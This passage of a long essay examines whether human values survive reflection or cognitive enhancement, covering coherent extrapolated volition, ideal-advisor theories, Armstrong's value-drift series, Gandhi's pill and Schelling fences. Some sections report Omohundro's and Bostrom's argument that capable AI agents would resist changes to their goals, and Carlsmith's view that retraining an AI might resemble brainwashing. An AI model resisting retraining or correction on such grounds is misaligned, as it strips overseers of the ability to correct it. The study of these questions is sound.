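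A companion page, *Normative extrapolated volition*, turns the same idea into a theory of what "right" means, in which asking what is right means asking where a process like this would lead. If Ruth's extrapolated self no longer gave her children a special place, then giving them one would never have been right for her, and the change would be a correction by definition, not a loss. Ruth could accept the proposal as a sensible precaution against her own mistakes without accepting this theory. In 2004 Yudkowsky himself denied that a CEV would have any moral authority.

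Yudkowsky did not think it should count for much if people today were horrified by the result. If Americans in 1800 had seen America in 2000, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. He concluded that something about a much better future is bound to horrify us. That is probably true, but it makes a bad outcome harder to recognise. If the Last Judge saw a world in which parents no longer loved their own children more than anyone else's, he would be horrified whether it was moral progress or a disaster.

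### The hunter and the film

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, argues that knowledge changes people's ultimate goals as well as how they pursue them. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill animals and become chief might, with a different education, have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared about an abstract puzzle. The post denies that he "really" wanted mathematics all along, arguing that people have no real wants independent of their circumstances.

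Someone who already knows a film has less reason to watch it, and someone who can buy meat in a supermarket has less reason to hunt. So when the AI tries to work out what Ruth would want if she knew everything, it might conclude that she doesn't want to see the film or discover anything. In another example, a person who would naturally cooperate with a stranger studies game theory and learns to betray the stranger for a larger payoff. The post asks whether the theory helped the person achieve their original goal or gave them a different one.

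Some of these examples cause more trouble than others. One reader replied that a person who cares about the stranger can keep cooperating whatever she learns about game theory, so someone who stops has either found a better way to get what he already wanted or confused himself. Another pointed out that there can be a fact about what someone values even if those values depend on circumstances. The hunter may want one thing in a forest and another in a university, and an AI could take both into account, but it would still have to decide whether to leave him in the forest.

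### The wiser self as an adviser

The film is easier to deal with. As another reader pointed out, the AI is supposed to ask what the wiser Ruth thinks the present Ruth should want, not what the wiser Ruth wants for herself. People often recommend films they don't want to see again.

Philosophers had worked out this *adviser model* earlier. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty himself, but he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie. Rosati (1995) calls theories like this "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and finds versions in Sidgwick,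 Rawls and Richard Brandt as well as Railton.

Lonnie wants to feel better, and his adviser only corrects his idea of how to do it. The hunter's adviser, however, might tell him to take up mathematics, which serves nothing he now cares about. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a philosophy blog post, doubts that a perfectly rational adviser would recommend anything beyond what best fulfilled the person's existing desires. If so, Ruth-Plus would help Ruth look after her children and find better concerts, and Ruth's values would stay as complex as they are now. But an adviser limited in this way could not have helped a slave-owner who saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Yudkowsky wanted CEV to allow for such moral growth.

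Rosati doubts that anyone could know what the adviser has to know. To compare the lives of a nun, a soldier and a composer, Ruth-Plus would have to know what each would be like for Ruth. But what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. If Ruth-Plus keeps the same character throughout, she will misjudge the lives that call for a different one. If her character changes with each life, she has no single point of view from which to compare them. Even if she could make the comparison, she might have become so unlike Ruth that Ruth could reasonably wonder why Ruth-Plus's opinion mattered.

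The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks values depend on our attitudes should prefer the attitudes of an improved self. We check the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, a moral realist has good reason to consult a better-informed Ruth because she is more likely to be right, but someone who thinks Ruth's attitudes *make* things valuable seems to have no such reason. David Sobel replied that informed desires are better because they respond to what a thing is really like. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

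Sobel's answer works well for Lonnie, who doesn't know what milk would do to him. It works less well when Ruth already knows the relevant facts about her children and two strangers' children, and only has to decide how much each should matter to her. Ruth could also say that she defers to a wiser self because she cares about not being mistaken. This is true of many people, but then the wiser self's authority rests on one of Ruth's present values, and she could withdraw it.

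### A brain the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been sympathetic to the view that a person's values are whatever an ideal version of that person would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he examines problems with this view. He imagines giving himself "full information". The result would be a creature with a brain the size of a galaxy rather than Joe with a few more facts, because a human brain couldn't hold that much.

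This galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith its favourite world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. It says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone mad. Under Yudkowsky's rules, an AI would not build the machines just because such a distant self wished for them, but it would listen carefully when a distant self objected to something, as galaxy Joe does to the puppies.

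Galaxy Joe might also have ended up with different values if he had learned or experienced the same things in a different order. Reflection would then be *path-dependent*. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. Suppose Ruth will read the novel and spend a year nursing sick strangers. If she nurses first, the novel may seem shallow to her. If she reads first, she may treat the year as a chance to impress people. The order may affect her final values even though she ends up with the same information either way. People in Dai's thread had already disagreed about whether there is a unique end point for reflection.

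An AI would therefore need to know which way of reflecting is right, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing. Facts about the world don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Ruth's own opinions about how to reflect may conflict, and if the AI treats them as final, she can never discover that they were mistaken. Asking the wiser Ruth instead is circular, and her approval would be a weak test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will probably be glad of the brainwashing.

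More checks don't solve the problem. Joe imagines ten copies of himself thinking about each step for a thousand years, then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years. He concludes that idealized selves can advise us but cannot tell us what to value, and that at some point a person has to choose. This seems right for Ruth, who can listen to several possible future selves and make up her own mind. It is less helpful to someone programming an AI for eight billion people, because the programmer's choice of advisers would affect everybody.

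One of Carlsmith's readers suggested a more modest approach. We could improve ourselves in small steps, starting with obvious problems such as the risk of extinction, and let each improved version decide how to take the next step.

### Seven Armstrongs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had already described how small steps could go wrong. In a LessWrong post called *Mahatma Armstrong*, he imagined a series of future selves:

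1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear boundary, and extends his concern to all living things.
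5. Armstrong 5 notices that life has no clear boundary either, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to someone, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep what remains perfectly still.

Each Armstrong willingly becomes the next one, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by Armstrong 7. Small changes can easily add up to this. If each self keeps 85 per cent of the previous one's values and never recovers those it drops, Armstrong 7 has about 38 per cent of the original values (0.85⁶). Armstrong thought this series was possible but did not claim it was likely. He did not consider Armstrong 7's values any better for having come from his own, since torture could also give him values he now rejects.

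The most direct reply is that some of the steps rest on bad arguments. A vague boundary around sentience doesn't make a cabbage as sentient as a dog, just as some men are bald and others are not, even though no exact number of hairs separates them. "Value everything worthwhile" is circular. Another reader noticed that Armstrong's altruism keeps expanding through the series without any explanation of why the things he is altruistic towards matter. If he cares about others because they can suffer, he has no reason to go on to plants and rocks. CEV is supposed to make Armstrong more intelligent, so he should notice these problems.

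That reply is convincing about this series, but another could reach an equally alarming result without any obvious mistake. Armstrong's readers proposed several more general repairs:

- *Show the AI the series as an example of what to avoid.* The reader who suggested this imagined the AI asking for the general rule that forbids the first bad step. The programmer admits he isn't smart enough to state one and asks the AI to make him smarter. The AI then asks which ways of making him smarter are safe.
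- *Let Armstrong 1 debate Armstrong 7, and accept the change only if he is persuaded.* A much more intelligent debater might win by manipulation. The AI could limit the debate to short statements with probabilities attached, but that might be too little to persuade a racist that racism is wrong.
- *Let Armstrong 1 foresee the result and veto it.* This would reliably prevent Armstrong 7, but it would also let the racist veto every future in which he is no longer one.
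- *Allow only two or three steps.* The values could not drift very far, but the limit depends on what counts as a step, because someone could describe the whole series as one large change. The reader who proposed it would also let the extrapolated self raise the limit later, which could start the series again.

All the general repairs except the first give the original self more control, so they protect its mistakes along with its values. A child with such control might refuse to grow up after learning that adults care more about work and less about play. Perhaps the best available combination is to correct errors of fact and logic freely but require the present person's agreement before changing what she cares about for its own sake. This would protect Ruth's love of her children and still help her if she were cruel only because she believed a lie, but it would not help someone who was cruel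 despite knowing all the facts.

Armstrong responded that now he knew where the path led, he would have to change it. This is close to refusing to let oneself change, and it conflicts with one of the main attractions of CEV. The Arbital page compares people who disagree about morality to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI, but they can agree on a method for finding the mass. A physicist who rejected the method because he disliked the answer would be cheating, since the electron's mass doesn't depend on his preferences. It isn't clear that Armstrong is cheating, because without an independent moral truth, nothing shows that the method was right and he was wrong.

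### Would reflective people converge?

Path dependence would matter much less if all the paths led to roughly the same values. Carlsmith mentions this hope, and adds that a lot of disagreement may be tolerable. Hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely treat both as mistakes even if those selves disagree about everything else. A limited version of CEV could work on this basis, preventing the things that almost no extrapolated self wants and doing very little else.

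In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that we shouldn't rely on most people coming to hold the right moral view and being motivated to act on it. If there is no moral truth independent of our attitudes, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. If there is such a truth, some people may never reflect on it, and others may recognise it without caring. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. For example, if one person wants Earth to stay as it is and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, both could get nearly everything they want. But trade works badly if people can gain by threatening what others care about, as in Cederborg's example.

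*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that CEV makes strong assumptions about convergence, and that even a coherent result could seem alien or undesirable to us now. Convergence would not prove that the result was correct. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one person imagined ten trillion different starting points leading to only a thousand end points, and took this as a sign of a faulty process. Another replied that there may be few satisfactory end points. If the AI's method of extrapolation strongly favoured short theories, Ruth, her colleague and her great-grandmother might all end up as utilitarians, more because of the method than because of their own values.

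### When the AI changes the values it follows

People will also change while the AI is studying them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that a single dominant AI would pull human values towards itself. If a machine could answer any question, research would feel pointless, and people might lose much of their curiosity. One reader suggested that the AI could refuse to solve some problems until people had solved others. The post's author thought this would make the remaining problems artificial, since everyone would know that the AI had left them unsolved on purpose. People enjoy the artificial problems in competitive games, but a scientist who wants to be the first to understand something would lose more than a chess player.

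The worry is less hypothetical in 2026, when hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for advice and developers use people's reactions to train the next models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the importance of privacy at 60 out of 100 on average, and an AI system wrongly estimates 40. Each year, people's average rating and the system's estimate each move a tenth of the way towards the other, and both end up at 50. The estimate is now correct, but only because people's own rating fell by 10 points. If the estimate moved half of the way each year and people moved only a twentieth, they would meet at about 58.

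The people in this example might not feel manipulated. One reader of the post imagined humans designing a paradise for dogs. We might remove the dogs' urge to dominate one another and teach them to enjoy art, and they probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another reader warned that not complaining about a change is different from choosing it.

CEV deals with part of this problem. The Arbital page rejects forecasting what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would influence the answer. CEV instead starts from people who exist now and asks what they would want under improved conditions. But the AI would still have to choose which arguments the imagined Ruth considered and in what order. If her reflection is path-dependent, that choice could determine what she concluded, and the real Ruth would have no way to check it.

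### Other things an AI could follow

An AI could follow people's present preferences instead. This would avoid galaxy Joe and Armstrong 7, and Armstrong himself wants his initial values to win when there is a large conflict. But the AI would give Fred the wrong box, and present preferences don't always determine what the AI should do. The Arbital page describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once, or it could explain the contradiction and ask again, which would already be extrapolating a little. Ruth wants people to tell her when she is wrong, so an AI that ignored everything she might learn would be ignoring one of her present preferences.

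Another option is the evolutionary account of values proposed on the Alignment Forum, which is based on what our drives do when they work normally. Its standard for error does not depend on what anyone later thinks, so it could rule out Armstrong 7 without any debate. But it might also count concern for distant strangers as a malfunction. It is hard to see why the conditions in which Ruth's drives evolved should have more authority over her than her considered opinion.

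People could instead do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then begin a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The Arbital page is compatible with this, since it says CEV is much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that carries out a limited task and removes the immediate danger.

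Real people can turn back when they notice a line of thought going badly, and they can try living by their new values before everyone adopts them. CEV would have to predict all of this. But a long reflection could be path-dependent too, and real people get tired, compete for status and persuade each other with bad arguments. The Arbital page suggests that, left alone for a thousand years, they might all accidentally drug themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains.

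Somebody would also have to keep the question open in the meantime by preventing any group from seizing power or building an AI with fixed values. MacAskill calls this a lock-in paradox, because people would have to make some rules very hard to change to keep everything else changeable. Those rules would express the values their writers held before the reflection began.

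## Gandhi's pill and the case for refusing to change

Armstrong rejected the path to a lifeless world because he could see where it led. Ruth might also foresee that amplification would change what she cares about, and she would then have to decide whether that is a reason to refuse it.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky and other writers on AI often use suggests why someone might refuse to change their values. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die, and he can foresee that he will kill people if he takes the pill. He therefore refuses it, even though he would be content with murder after taking it.

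### Why agents protect their goals

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that nearly any sufficiently capable AI would refuse to change its goals, as Gandhi would. An agent judges a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by whether it serves the goals it already has. An agent that loves books would foresee that a change in its goals could lead it to burn them, and it would reject the change to protect the books. The same reasoning applies whatever the goal is, even if it is only to win at chess.

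Omohundro adds that such an agent would want to understand itself in detail before changing anything, because a mistake in its own design could affect everything it did afterwards. Self-understanding would help this agent protect its values, whereas in most of the arguments about Ruth it threatens hers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this aim *goal-content integrity* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He applies it only to *final* goals, which an agent has for their own sake, so Ruth can happily give up a plan for helping her children when she finds a better one. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity could be even more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, since such software might not care which copy continues as long as one has the same goals.

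He also defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, becoming more intelligent would not in itself require Ruth to stop loving her children. But the thesis is about what is possible, and a particular treatment could still damage her love for them. Bostrom warns that enhancing a mind copied from a human brain could corrupt its values. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction and planning, and leaves open whether being fully rational takes more than that skill.

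Bostrom allows four main exceptions, in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- *Signalling.* If others can inspect an agent's goals and won't trade with it because it might cheat, the agent could adopt the goal of keeping its word. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a grimmer case, in which an agent comes to value revenge because this will deter attackers.
- *Other people's preferences.* Others may care what the agent wants, and the agent may wish to please or frustrate them.
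- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent may want to become compassionate, like Anthony, the sociopath who wished he wanted to help others.
- *Storage costs.* If a goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

The last exception could make values simpler. Suppose Ruth spends one unit of effort a year maintaining an unusual concern, which would be worth 1,000 units if the right situation arose. If that has a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year, the concern is worth only 0.2 units a year, and she should let it go. If amplification reduces the effort of remembering to a hundredth, maintaining the concern takes only 0.01 units a year, and she should keep it.

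Bostrom admits that people often seem happy to let their values drift, partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to be a person who loves someone in that way, or they want the experiences and social role of a parent. These explanations are plausible, but we could explain almost any change of values by supposing that the person had wanted to change.

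Whether Gandhi should refuse the pill also depends on exactly what he values. The LessWrong user erratio asked whether Gandhi should take it if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. He probably should if he wants as few people as possible to die, but not if he wants never to become a killer. Similarly, suppose he were offered money to take the pill and could first give it away to save 200 people, but would murder 50 after taking the pill. If he only cared about the number of deaths, he should accept.

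So Omohundro's argument implies that agents should judge each change by the goals they have now, not that they should refuse every change. If amplification made Ruth twice as good at protecting her children and only slightly less devoted to them, her present love for them could be a reason to accept it.

### One per cent at a time

Gandhi easily recognises the danger of a pill that would turn him into a murderer, but a series of smaller changes could mislead him. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. Gandhi accepts because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity, and Alexander then repeats the offer.

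Gandhi might decide that he can safely go down to 95 per cent of his original pacifism and collect $5 million. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism, so going down to 90 per cent seems as acceptable to him as 95 per cent did to the original. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five points less pacifist, the last one ends up murdering people.

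To use invented numbers, suppose Gandhi judges, before he takes any pills, that *n* pills would do as much harm as losing *n*²/10 million dollars. Large departures from pacifism are then much worse than small ones.

| Pills taken | Money received ($ million) | Harm by his original values ($ million) | Net result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
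| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Five pills is the best choice by his original values. But once he has taken five, he measures the harm of more pills against his new values. The next five again seem to bring $5 million and do $2.5 million of harm, so he takes them, and he repeats this reasoning until he has taken all 100. Refusing every pill would have been far better than taking all 100, though not as good as stopping at five.

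Alexander therefore suggests that Gandhi set a limit before he starts. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the example, the later Gandhi can gain at most $2.5 million by continuing, so the threat of losing possessions worth $3 million to him would stop him, if he still values them after five pills.

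Alexander calls a limit of this kind a *Schelling fence*, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on options that stand out. Alexander has used one to stop playing a computer game at night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they still do. But if he regards midnight as the only limit he would ever respect, playing past it means playing all night, and that frightens him into going to bed.

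Ruth could raise her intelligence in small steps and agree in advance to stop if her sister noticed that she was losing interest in her children. But her problem is harder than Gandhi's, because he knows how much pacifism each pill removes and is sure that losing it is bad. Ruth might not notice a 1 per cent decline in her affection, and an agreement strict enough to prevent it could also keep her from outgrowing a prejudice.

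### Pills and reasons

Gandhi's pill changes what he wants without giving him any reason to think killing is right. Suppose he were instead about to read a book that would persuade him that killing is justified when nothing else can stop a massacre. If he knew the book's argument was sound, the fact that it would change his mind would be evidence that he was already wrong, and he would have no good reason to avoid reading it.

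Beliefs about ordinary facts work the same way. If Ruth knows that a careful inspection will convince her that a bridge is unsafe, she should stay off it today. But she learns nothing about the bridge from knowing that a hypnotist will convince her of the same thing.

Amplification could resemble the inspection and the hypnotist at once. A drug might improve Ruth's reasoning and also weaken her emotions, much as damage to one area of the brain made patients more utilitarian without giving them any new arguments. She might then cite good arguments for a change that the drug had caused. The people in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never held, so a fluent explanation wouldn't prove that reasons had changed her mind.

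The comparison with the bridge also assumes that there is an independent moral truth. Without one, Ruth could still prefer changes that come from arguments, but only because she currently respects that way of changing.

Growing up seems to be a stronger objection to Gandhi's reasoning, since it changes people's values a great deal and few adults regret it.

But a lack of regret proves little, since the murderous Gandhi wouldn't regret taking the pill either. The fact that growing up usually preserves a great deal is more informative. Most adults still love the people they loved as children, and they can remember why a favourite toy mattered so much. The murderous Gandhi couldn't defend his new desire in any way the original would accept. Ruth could therefore ask whether her later self could explain a change in terms she already respects. Most of the changes that come with growing up would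 pass this test and the pill would fail it, but improvements too advanced for her to follow would fail it too.

### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some of their most important choices by predicting how they would value the results. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as what red looks like. Some also change what she cares about most. Paul calls experiences that do both *transformative*, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

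Her best-known imaginary example is becoming a vampire. All your friends have done it. They say that they love it and would never go back, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try.

You would normally compare two lives by how much you would value each. But you don't know what a vampire's life is like, so you can't say how much you would value it. Becoming a vampire would also change your values. Suppose human life scores 50 and vampire life 10 by your present values, but 20 and 90 by a vampire's. Each life scores higher by the values that go with it, and comparing the scores doesn't settle which values to use.

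Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't help much, because they would feel the same whether they had discovered a better life or just acquired a taste for the one they now have. Prospective parents can consult surveys of other parents, but the first amplified person would have no survey to consult. Even for parents, Paul objects that an average doesn't tell a particular woman what motherhood would be like for her, and that if she relied on it she would no longer be choosing by imagining her own future.

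Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That desire is a reasonable basis for a choice that mainly affects the person making it, but a terrible reason for Gandhi to take the pill. He doesn't need to know how it feels to be a murderer to foresee that people would die. Similarly, Ruth may have no idea how the world would look to her after amplification, but she can still ask whether she would be likely to neglect her children.

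### Agar and Bostrom on staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people already know enough to refuse very large enhancements. In *Humanity's end*, Agar (2010) defends a *species-relative* view, on which the value of an experience depends partly on the kind of being that has it. On this view, people may rightly value things that would be worthless to beings of another kind, and so have a strong reason to remain human.

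Agar supports some forms of human enhancement. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, notes that an earlier book by Agar defended technologies that would let parents enhance their future children, as long as the enhancements enriched the children's life plans and did not constrain them. Agar has since endorsed raising people's abilities to about the highest level humans can now reach, but he objects to going far beyond it.

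For example, Ruth's enjoyment of a fugue may depend partly on having to work to follow it. If she could grasp the piece all at once, as she now grasps a nursery rhyme, she might find it dull. If she became so intelligent that even her grown-up children seemed like toddlers, she might still love them, but she would lose much of what they share. The new Ruth would probably enjoy other things. Agar can accept this and say that those pleasures give the present Ruth no reason to give up what she loves. His argument is like Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill, although Ruth's change would not lead her to murder anyone.

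Bostrom (2008) wants to go much further. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* defines a *posthuman* as someone with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Bostrom concentrates on healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues first that some posthuman lives would be very good, and then that it could be very good *for us* to become posthuman. Only the second claim conflicts with Agar, who could agree that posthumans would enjoy their lives.

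Bostrom considers three reasons to doubt the second claim: a posthuman might not be the same person, she might have to break her commitments to people or projects, and a valuable way of life might be lost. He thinks someone is more likely to remain the same person if the change is gradual, if she freely chooses each step, and if she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires. Gandhi's weaker pills meet most of these conditions, since he takes them one at a time, agrees to each and forgets nothing. But he loses a basic desire, so keeping the right desires protects him far more than the other conditions do.

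Ruth's commitment to her children is a reason to refuse amplification only if it would make her a worse mother. That might depend on whether the children could be amplified too, because the family could then change together and still understand one another.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom also wonders what great artists of the past might have become with much longer, healthier lives. They might have turned into grumpy old men who talked only about the achievements of their youth, or they might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Since we can't rule out the better outcome, Bostrom thinks we have a reason to find out.

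In the same essay he uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for Ruth if she would want to want it after becoming fully acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. This theory is close to the adviser model. Some of Ruth's own values might then lie in lives she can't yet imagine, in which case Agar would be wrong to say that posthuman goods give her no reason to change.

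That answers Agar only if Ruth accepts the theory. She also doesn't know what she might lose. An explorer who dislikes a new country can go home, but an amplified Ruth might not want to become her old self again, even if a doctor could reverse the treatment. Bostrom's posthuman essay opens with George Berkeley's remark that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would loathe returning to this world, even to sit on a throne. Bostrom presumably means to make the angel's life sound attractive. The remark also describes Agar's fear fairly well, because if Berkeley is right, a better life could spoil the one we have.

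Bostrom and Toby Ord separately challenge people like Agar with what they call the *reversal test*. Anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level is about right. Agar can answer that our projects and relationships have developed around roughly our present abilities, so a huge change in either direction would disrupt them.

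This explains why very large changes are risky but not why the danger would begin just above the best that humans have achieved. The human maximum may work better as a Schelling fence. It stands out, people can check whether someone has crossed it, and a person who crossed it slightly would find the next limit harder to defend.

### Lewis and the power to remake values

Ruth and Gandhi are each deciding about their own values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis predicted that science would eventually let a few hundred people in one generation choose what all later generations would value. He called these people the *Conditioners*.

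Lewis was a moral realist who believed in a natural moral law, which he called the *Tao* and thought cultures around the world had broadly recognised. Teachers within such a tradition pass on standards that bind them too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. The Conditioners, by contrast, would resemble poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

He also doubted that the Conditioners would have any standard to guide them. They couldn't rely on a sense of duty, because they would have to decide whether people should keep having one. Lewis expected that once they had dismissed every value that was supposed to have objective authority, they would act on impulse, above all the desire for their own pleasure. That desire had never depended on such authority, so losing faith in the Tao would not discredit it. He was therefore predicting that people who could remake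 their values would end up with very simple ones.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis gives anti-realists, who reject moral realism, too few options. Even if disbelief in the Tao led to tyranny, that would not show that the Tao exists. People can also believe that their values are part of nature and still have them. If they could make themselves love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty, they could refuse because the change would remove joy and beauty from their lives. Lewis would object that they were using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith sees nothing confused about this, since anti-realists never thought they were appealing to a higher standard.

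The same reasoning protects Gandhi, and it seems to answer Lewis's prediction, because Ruth can go on loving her children without the Tao, just as she could on Street's view. But it doesn't guarantee that the Conditioners would value the right things, and a cruel Conditioner could protect his cruelty in the same way.

Carlsmith also distinguishes choosing who will exist from changing someone who already exists. He imagines choosing whether a machine will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Choosing Bob does not enslave him, even if the chooser correctly predicts everything he will do, because he still acts on his own reasons. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she resembles Bob would be very different, because she already has values and would object. Ruth's treatment falls between these cases because it would alter an existing person, but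 with that person's consent.

The method used to change someone's values also matters. Carlsmith is happy for people to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by gradient descent on his brain. Developers use gradient descent to train AI systems, repeatedly adjusting a network's internal connections to improve its output. He thinks a realist should care about this difference too, because even if a true set of values existed, that wouldn't entitle anyone to force it on other people. Neither view gives parents a simple rule, though, because young children don't yet have settled values to respect.

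Carlsmith also describes something like the reverse of Gandhi's pill. A Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. The Nazi would never agree to this, even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks we may shoot, because the man is about to commit murder. We could not justify using the dart on a peaceful neighbour who spends her days stacking boxes of paperclips, however odd her values seem to us.

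Carlsmith applies this distinction to AI. If a system's welfare matters morally and it doesn't want its values changed, further training may be ethically similar to brainwashing. That could be justified to stop the system from killing people, but he thinks it would be much harder to justify turning a peaceful system into an ideal servant.

### When reflection drives people apart

Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature, or intelligence alone, to produce a good future, so he wants human values to guide it. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks why someone this suspicious should trust other human beings.

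The worry depends on the claim that value is fragile. People with different values can agree about nearly every ordinary choice and disagree completely about the best possible future. Carlsmith quotes an analogy from Alexander about trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines run together between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it hardly matters which one a passenger takes on that stretch. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

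Classical and negative utilitarians show how this could happen with values. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, while a negative utilitarian wants only to minimise suffering. Both would support a hospital that relieves ten units of pain. But suppose one of them gains control of the whole future and can create a world with a million units of happiness and ten of suffering. The classical utilitarian scores this world at 999,990, but the negative utilitarian scores it at −10 and would prefer an empty universe, which scores 0.

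Non-utilitarians can have this problem too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future in which people repeat the best experiences forever, or live in experience machines. Yudkowsky thinks either future would lose nearly everything of value. If those friends would still hold these views after full reflection, their ideal futures might seem almost as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips.

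Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect an AI's goals to go wrong partly because its mind will be a messy collection of mechanisms, and small details will determine how it resolves conflicts between them. Yudkowsky also argues that reality corrects false predictions but not a mistaken choice of final goals. Carlsmith points out that both points also apply to humans. Our similar bodies, brains and upbringings may keep us closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown that we are close enough.

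Ruth can extend this suspicion to herself. Her own values might change slightly when she falls in love or reads a book. If any small difference in values could ruin the future, she should distrust her future self as well as her neighbours, and the only safe ruler would be Ruth exactly as she is now. By the same reasoning, Gandhi would have to refuse any book that might change his values, as well as the pill.

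Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, and he questions how fragile value is. He also argues that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent takes control of everything and pursues its goals to the limit. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because they share some moral norms and partly because laws, incentives and the power of others restrain them.

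One of his readers made a similar argument against the fear of AI. If people's values don't overlap, each additional person slightly reduces our share of power in favour of someone with different aims. By that reasoning, each of us should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion, but the reader doubted that we would be better off in the smaller world. People with other values also do useful work, trade with us and invent things we enjoy.

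The comparison works only while nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Carlsmith warns that AI could remove the protection this gives people, and that many competing AI systems would not restore it if none of them cared about people. Amplification could also remove it if only a few people had access. If Ruth became far more powerful than her neighbours, they would have good reason to worry about how her values had changed, even if she had thought carefully about every change and regretted none.

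## Making people smarter so that they can solve AI alignment

Ruth's neighbours would have good reason to fear a much more intelligent Ruth, but some of the people most worried about AI want to create people like her. They think today's researchers aren't intelligent enough to align a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human), but more intelligent researchers might be. The plan works only if those researchers still care about everyone else after the enhancement, so it depends on human values surviving amplification.

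Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this plan in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its page *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares AI researchers to alchemists who thought they knew how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that feeling from real knowledge. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first badly aligned superintelligence to kill everyone, so researchers would have to get alignment right the first time.

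Einstein came close to doing this in physics when he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks were seen to run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. That would take self-understanding as well as intelligence, and philosophers' training did not stop their judgments from being affected by the order in which they saw cases.

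### "Pre-aligned" people

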